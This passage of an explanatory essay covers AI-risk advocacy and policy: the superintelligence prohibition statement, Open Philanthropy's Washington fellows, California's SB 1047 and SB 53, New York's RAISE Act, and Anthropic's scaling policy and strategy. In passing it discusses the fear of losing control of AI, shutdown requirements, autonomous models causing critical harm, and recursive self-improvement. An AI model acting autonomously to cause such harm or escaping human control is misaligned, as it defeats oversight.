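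He is right that delay can lead to deaths, and Bostrom made a similar point in 2003 about technology that might halt ageing. About 60 million people die every year, so a six-month pause would mean 30 million more deaths on the extreme assumption that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in the world. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the pause would therefore be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion). If AI would have prevented one death in ten, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points would be enough.

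In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk at 0.38 percent and specialists put it at 3 percent. On the generous assumption, a pause would have to remove all of the risk the superforecasters estimated, or an eighth of the risk the specialists estimated. On the more modest assumption, it would have to remove about a tenth of the superforecasters' figure or an eightieth of the specialists'. This comparison doesn't apply to Andreessen, because he thinks the risk is practically zero and calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error. A better argument for his side is that a six-month pause might not have lowered the risk at all, since nobody had shown that laboratories could solve much in that time.

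### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third statement that asked for much more than the 2023 letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban has no end date, and an Asia Times contributor who had signed the statement stressed that it was not another temporary pause. Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", because it would end once developers could meet the safety requirement.

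The statement also drew a different kind of signatory. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and an adviser to the Pope. By August 2026 the statement had more than 134,000 signatures.

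The institute released an opinion poll with the statement. In the poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because the other 95 percent may include people who were undecided or who wanted faster development under some rules. The 64 percent is the relevant figure for the statement, and it is still a clear majority.

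In March 2026 the institute and dozens of other organisations issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. It repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and demands off-switches for powerful systems. It also opposes AI monopolies and calls for people to have rights over personal data that companies use for training, for developers to be liable for defects, and for tests of whether a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts. It would allow criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm or break the rules that protect children.

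Teachers' and actors' unions, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies endorsed it. So did MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, Effective Altruism Estonia, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) also names Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who in June 2023 had called talk of AI extinction "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Globaia, which promotes the TESCREAL argument, endorsed it alongside two of that argument's targets.

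The declaration includes part of the critics' argument. In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors described the institute as generally aligned with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space. The institute has now endorsed the declaration, which condemns an "influential fringe" for wanting to alter or replace humanity. The two sides have also moved closer on what the law should require of companies, which was always easier to agree on than the chance of extinction.

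The dispute among researchers has narrowed much less. None of the four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" is among the prominent endorsers the institute announced. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Hanna and Bender reject both the promise and the threat of AGI and ask what social problems people use such talk to cover up. Silva's 2026 paper still describes AI safety as a movement with deep ties to eugenics. The coalition's breadth may also have limited what the declaration could cover. Conservatives and progressives could agree about children, jobs and the power of large companies, but the declaration does not mention racial or gender bias, the subject Gebru became known for.

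## The campaign for AI laws in Washington and California

People who feared an AI catastrophe also tried to change the law, because open letters aren't binding. In Washington, Open Philanthropy paid for congressional fellows and think-tank research. In California, the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and President Trump revoked the main federal rules in 2025. California and New York have since adopted laws that require much less of companies.

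### Fellows and think tanks

Few congressional staff know much about AI, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits lend experts to the government and pay their salaries. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described how Open Philanthropy used this arrangement. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for the three senators leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before building advanced AI.

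Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not assign fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and for Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three senators, told Politico the senators made their own decisions. The office of Todd Young, another of the three, said its fellow had little involvement in AI policy.

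The think tanks received much more. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. In the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET, and that September he became a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic.

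In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the plan was not final and that no funder could influence its conclusions.

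### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. Such a cluster could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so a company able to train a reportable model would usually have had to report its computers as well.

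Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, traced much of section 4 to RAND. In a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited a Politico report that RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" drafts. He also noted that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. RAND said it had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order.

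RAND seems to have influenced the section, although others were also proposing that companies report on large models. But the order did not include licensing, the central idea of the plan Alstott had circulated in April. Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under his own order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The White House text rules out using the order to create a licensing system.

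### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, borrowed Biden's computing threshold and added a minimum training cost. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and half as much the next, a developer would then have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. Someone who adapted a covered model became responsible as a developer only after spending more than $10 million on computing to do it.

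Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control. The bill would also have required a published safety plan, with trade secrets removed, that described the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit.

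Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime. This category most closely matched the fear that people would lose control of AI. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

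The attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the fine could be up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could also award damages, which the bill did not cap.

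Other clauses would let employees seek a court order if their company punished them for reporting dangers, and would require cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The state would also set up a nine-member board and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

Wiener narrowed the bill in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, lists the changes. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and the threat of prosecution for perjury, and replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. He also limited fines against developers to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic had requested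 this last change, and that the attorney general could previously have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The change was a large concession because a fine imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent deaths.

### Supporters, opponents and polls

The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigned on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI shared widely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did unions that represent actors and service workers. After the August changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it still worried about a state agency's power to set binding rules for auditors, according to Campus Technology's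 *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called it "fundamentally flawed" and urged a national approach instead. Andrew Ng, Tegmark's example of a techno-sceptic, told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it publicly the next day.

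Both sides also commissioned polls. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and create liability for catastrophic harm, then gave arguments from each side. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59 percent in favour in July. The Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. In that poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) told voters that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument for the bill.

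The American Prospect published the Chamber's question, and Wiener called it the most manipulative he had ever seen. AIPI's director then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the result.

| Poll (2024) | Who wrote or commissioned it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | – |
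| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| August | Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber | 28% | 46% |
| September | AIPI and Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

The September poll is the best of these because each side could reject unfair wording, but its main question left out the $100 million threshold. The gap between 28 and 77 percent suggests that many voters had no firm opinion and were reacting to the description they had just read.

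### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, and so applied strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic tasks.

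He was right that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. But the bill let a state agency adjust the threshold, and vetoing it left small models unregulated too. His point about use works well for a program that screens job applicants but less well for bioweapons, because the same general model can help a student do homework and help a terrorist make a virus, and the terrorist will not follow rules for users.

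Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, did not believe that Newsom wanted stricter rules. His Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 our side of the story*, based largely on anonymous accounts from other supporters, points instead to wealthy opponents such as the investor Ron Conway. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. The donation is a possible motive, but it does not show that Conway changed Newsom's decision.

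### The laws of 2025

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Wiener used the group's recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, according to Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice. Encode also told CalMatters that Newsom's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

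New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill that June. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with terms close to California's.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
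|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
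| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Both laws rely mainly on publicity. A company writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for breaking its promises, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. A $1 million fine is also trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Unlike the Asilomar principles, though, these laws bind companies. Congress could override them, and a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would override some state laws.

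### Did donors buy influence out of public view?

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy used Horizon to hide where the fellows' money came from. Horizon named its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, but a citizen who met a fellow in a Senate office would not have known who paid for the job. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Alstott's request for secrecy is harder to defend, because he was privately lobbying for a law while his employer presented itself as an independent source of research.

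Some versions of the charge claim more than the evidence supports. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where Buchanan helped restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later supported those limits. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so CSET's donors were not paying for his White House work. Buchanan said that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

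Technology companies and their investors have used similar methods. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reported that the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank that favours lighter AI rules, did not disclose a board member with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia until reporters found out. The Revolving Door Project has counted 22 former Biden officials who went to work for OpenAI.

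The companies also spend far more on lobbying itself. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024, eight times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first Horizon fellows. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now said he would need to know the specific threat before legislating.

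In California, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator hired lobbyists close to Newsom. The American Prospect calculated that three House members who opposed SB 1047 had received $4.2 million over their careers from technology companies, investors and their employees.

Critics of the safety side sometimes claim that it has more money. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a campaign group's estimate that a network of "doomers" around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, and calls the use of that figure deceptive. Known donors have given much less to AI safety, so the total must include other causes. But Open Philanthropy's $97 million for CSET was large by think tank standards, and its spending on research and staff does not appear in lobbying totals. Critics have a fair complaint about disclosure. The record does not support the claim that donors got the laws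 they wanted, since Congress never passed licensing, Trump revoked the order and Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Did the rules protect large companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend rules to their own advantage. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, which would entrench their lead. Sam Altman had asked Congress for such a system. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies that already had vast resources, and so would help smaller rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners".

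Raji's argument is strong against licensing, since the government could keep a newcomer out of the market. It is weaker against SB 1047, which did not require permission to train or release a model and exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million training one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also noted that the bill's risk assessments resembled what leading developers said they already did. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is evidence against the idea that the largest companies were behind it.

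Their opposition does not settle the matter, because a company can dislike even a rule that hurts its rivals more. If compliance cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, that would be 2 percent of the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.2 percent of the cost of a $1 billion one, so the burden would be proportionally largest for a company just above the threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

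Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had a better complaint. Li was wrong to warn that the shutdown rule would cripple them, because it covered only copies that the developer controlled. But developers also had to take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies did not enable critical harm. A company can cut off a dangerous user if it keeps its model on its own servers, but not once it has published the model. Supporters would answer that this is why publishing a dangerous model is risky. Even so, the reasonable-care requirement would have made open release harder, and small companies and university researchers who build on published models might have lost access to some of them.

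### Did catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments dealt with public opinion, but Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian were worried about Congress. Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", told Politico that lawmakers might have time for only one AI law, and he did not want that law to address what he called "speculative science fiction". RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could study both kinds of risk at once. Analysts can, but this does not address Venkatasubramanian's concern about lawmakers' limited time.

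California is the best test, since SB 1047 dominated debate about AI there for months. Newsom vetoed that bill, which addressed catastrophic risks, but in the 30 days before the veto he signed more than a dozen bills on present harms, which he called specific, known risks of AI. He cited them as evidence that the state was already acting. Colorado had also adopted a law against discrimination by AI systems that May, according to Inside Global Tech. Congress passed no general AI law on either present harms or catastrophic risks, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes.

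One case fits the critics' account better. AB 2930, a California bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, failed in the same weeks that SB 1047 passed. But business groups had also lobbied against AB 2930. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that had backed SB 1047, so she evidently did not see the two bills as rivals.

The veto pushed some safety advocates towards the critics' causes. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a broader campaign that also covered disinformation, AI ethics and union concerns. Dean Ball urged them not to, because he feared that AI safety would become a general movement against AI. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on topics like transparency and whistleblowers, and SB 53 ended up close to this.

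## Anthropic and the argument for building the technology one fears

Anthropic had influence in California's debate partly because it was building the kind of model the bills covered. Its founders had left OpenAI over safety, and many of its first employees and investors came from effective altruism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. The company now sells some of the most capable AI systems. On 19 November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, while protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on part of its work.

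### The split from OpenAI

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Sam Altman did not get along. They spoke in 2026, after OpenAI's board had publicly made a similar complaint about Altman, so hindsight may have sharpened their accounts.

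Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. FTX supplied most of the next round. The two largest donors to AI safety research therefore became shareholders in a company that safety researchers would have to judge. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

Anthropic's founders do not accept the label "effective altruist". *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei denies any current affiliation with the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with effective altruism, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called such answers evasive. The post accepted that the founders could describe themselves as they liked, but called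 it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement.

Anthropic has clear ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was among the first to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic. Stock also cites a former employee who recalled that an interviewer asked whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer.

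Émile Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. That description was more accurate in 2021 than it is now, because Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and thousands of shareholders who never signed an effective altruist pledge. But effective altruists helped found, fund and staff the company, and the founders leave that out of their answers.

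### The trust and the scaling policy

Anthropic, like OpenAI since 2025, is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives its stated purpose as the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company but elect some of its directors. The first five included Jason Matheny of RAND, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Zachary Robinson, who soon became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

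The trust has less power than this suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's prospectus for investors and concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. Mowshowitz thinks it looks sensible for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

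OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that they could not run a company whose staff had turned against them. Anthropic's arrangement avoids that problem by letting founders and staff make the final decisions, but outsiders can do little if the founders' judgement fails.

The company's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need Level 3 safeguards, including strong protection against theft. Anthropic promised to pause training if models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards.

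Anthropic has loosened the policy more than once. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith mentions two complaints from the AI safety community: that Anthropic trained Level 3 models before defining the tests that would warn of the next level, despite promising to define them first, and that it narrowed its rules on theft so they no longer covered theft by employees with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Carlsmith had not looked into the details and thought the changes might be reasonable, but he still took them as a reminder that a voluntary policy can guarantee little once competition gets fierce.

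The third version of the policy made a bigger change. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the complaints along with Amodei's reply, which defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. The promise to pause had been the main difference between the policy and an ordinary statement of good intentions.

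### The argument for taking part

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". By showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one cautious company builds it.
2. It is better to have cautious developers at the front than to leave the front to careless ones.
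3. A company at the front can do safety research on the most capable models, set norms that its rivals copy, and inform the law.
4. These gains outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the race.

If all four are true, people who fear the technology should help to build it.

Carlsmith's essay is a useful test of the argument because he accepts its conclusion while conceding most of the objections. He is a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, eventually leading the team that examined its assumptions about AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI, Claude, should behave. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate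 plan for building superintelligence, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time.

One reader found it incredible that Carlsmith's essay read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" yet ended with him taking the job. Another answered that he simply weighed the objections differently.

### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

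Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". David Krueger gave Canadian members of parliament a similar account of what the heads of AI companies believe. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said they were a few years from building something that scared them and wanted somebody to defuse the race, but generally did not think anyone could.

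Carlsmith relies on this premise more than on any other. He does not think new medicines or economic growth justify the present risk, even for someone entirely selfish, who would probably also be better off with a few years' delay. The only good reason he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may do it first. But he thinks this problem has a clear solution in principle, which he calls "capability restraint." Governments and companies could make and enforce an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to do so safely.

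The claim that "it is coming anyway" is reasonable when one company is deciding whether to quit, but weak when all the companies could agree to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies are racing and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. If one quits and the others carry on, the race slows a little and the risk falls to 19 percent (leaving aside any safety work the company was doing). If all five stop under a binding agreement, the risk falls to 5 percent.

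Carlsmith rejects the argument that a company should act as it wants everyone to act, and so quit, because rivals who think alike will do the same. Some competitors have made it clear that they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint would not lead them to stop.

Nobody has shown that an enforceable agreement is out of reach. In July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the White House to slow their own companies down, evidently thinking that a government could do so. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that stopping the race is entirely possible and that business interests are the obstacle. If he is right, a company that calls the technology inevitable while lobbying against strict limits helps make it inevitable. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready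 to support the right kind of restraint and might one day have to drop out of the race by itself.

### Whether a cautious company stays cautious

Anthropic has made decisions that cost it money. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed its support for SB 53, very strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of these decisions, but he does not doubt that they were costly.

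Anthropic's position on the race has moved a long way. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors understood the company to be committed to not pushing the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. At first it did take costly steps to hold back. It later stopped, and Calvin lists its view by 2026 as "you can't do safety from second place". Carlsmith distinguishes breaking a promise from giving way after sincere reluctance. That distinction is fair as a judgement of character, but it is less help in predicting what the company will do next, because in both cases the company dropped its caution when caution became expensive.

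Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. He distrusts arguments for Anthropic that depend on it doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business, and he wishes he were more confident that it would quit the race if it ought to. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most unilateral slowing. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but it will follow the other "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the rest of the industry does too. He also finds that Anthropic's main business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei signed the 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for strict control of recursively self-improving systems.

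Another problem is that the same argument can justify one new company after another. OpenAI's founders thought Google was too careless to lead AI development alone, and Anthropic's founders thought the same of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever has since founded Safe Superintelligence. Each group may have been right about the one before. But if every group that distrusts the leaders starts another company, the number of competitors keeps growing, and competition is the main reason the founders gave for expecting developers to neglect safety.

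### What being at the front has achieved

According to Carlsmith, a leading AI company is unusually well placed to study alignment on the most capable models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour, show other companies how to test for danger, and tell governments what is happening. It can also switch much of its effort to automated safety research when AI systems become good enough to do it. Researchers without access to the most capable models can do little of this.

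The effect on norms is fairly well documented. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish safety plans, turning one company's voluntary practice into law in a little over two years. Outside evaluation may be spreading in a similar way. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluation group METR access much like that of its employees, as described in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups in November, but it may not have been following Anthropic's example, since it had already let METR test its internal monitoring that summer.

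Weaker safety norms can also spread. A rival that followed Anthropic in promising to pause can now drop its promise too, and point out that even the most cautious company found the promise impractical.

Anthropic's influence on the law has also been mixed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting any AI regulation was politically risky. A year later, safety advocates attacked its draft of a federal bill as too weak. Lawmakers listen to leading AI companies, which will sometimes use that access to protect themselves.

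### Whether the gains outweigh the added speed

In the example of the five companies, one company's presence raises the risk from 19 to 20 percent through speed alone. It makes the world safer only if its research, example and influence remove more than a twentieth of the total risk. That share is small, but it would rise to more than a quarter if the company's presence raised the risk from 15 to 20 percent. Nobody can measure either the risk the company adds or the risk it removes.

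Carlsmith judges that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, partly because he feels worse when he imagines today's industry without it, though he is less sure of this than he would like. The thought experiment leaves out what Anthropic's staff would be doing otherwise. If hundreds of safety researchers would have worked for governments, universities and nonprofits, the world without Anthropic would have more independent expertise and one fewer company in the AI race. Carlsmith grants that the company may be absorbing too much of the field's talent, and that his own move there makes this slightly worse.

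The evidence on speed has grown since he wrote. Calvin noted that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks and that the company uses enormous amounts of computing power to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Amodei answered that this is ordinary business for a company at the frontier. That is true, but it is also the critics' point, because a company has to move fast to stay at the frontier.

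Carlsmith does not think the answer settles whether he should work there. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will normally add to the harm, but a particular job can still do good, and he thinks colleagues who study safety at less careful companies are right to stay. One reader objected that he had ignored an obvious alternative, campaigning for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and everyone else. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he felt comfortable taking shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value, but acknowledged that some risk of bias remained.

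Some of the four premises are stronger than others. Other companies would plausibly build powerful AI without Anthropic, and Anthropic has influenced norms. The weakest premises are that a cautious company will stay cautious at the frontier and that its benefits outweigh a harm nobody can measure. The argument better justifies staying in a race that has already started than founding another competitor.

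### The break with safety advocates

For most of its five years, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers and campaigners among its closest allies. Several of them publicly broke with it in autumn 2026.

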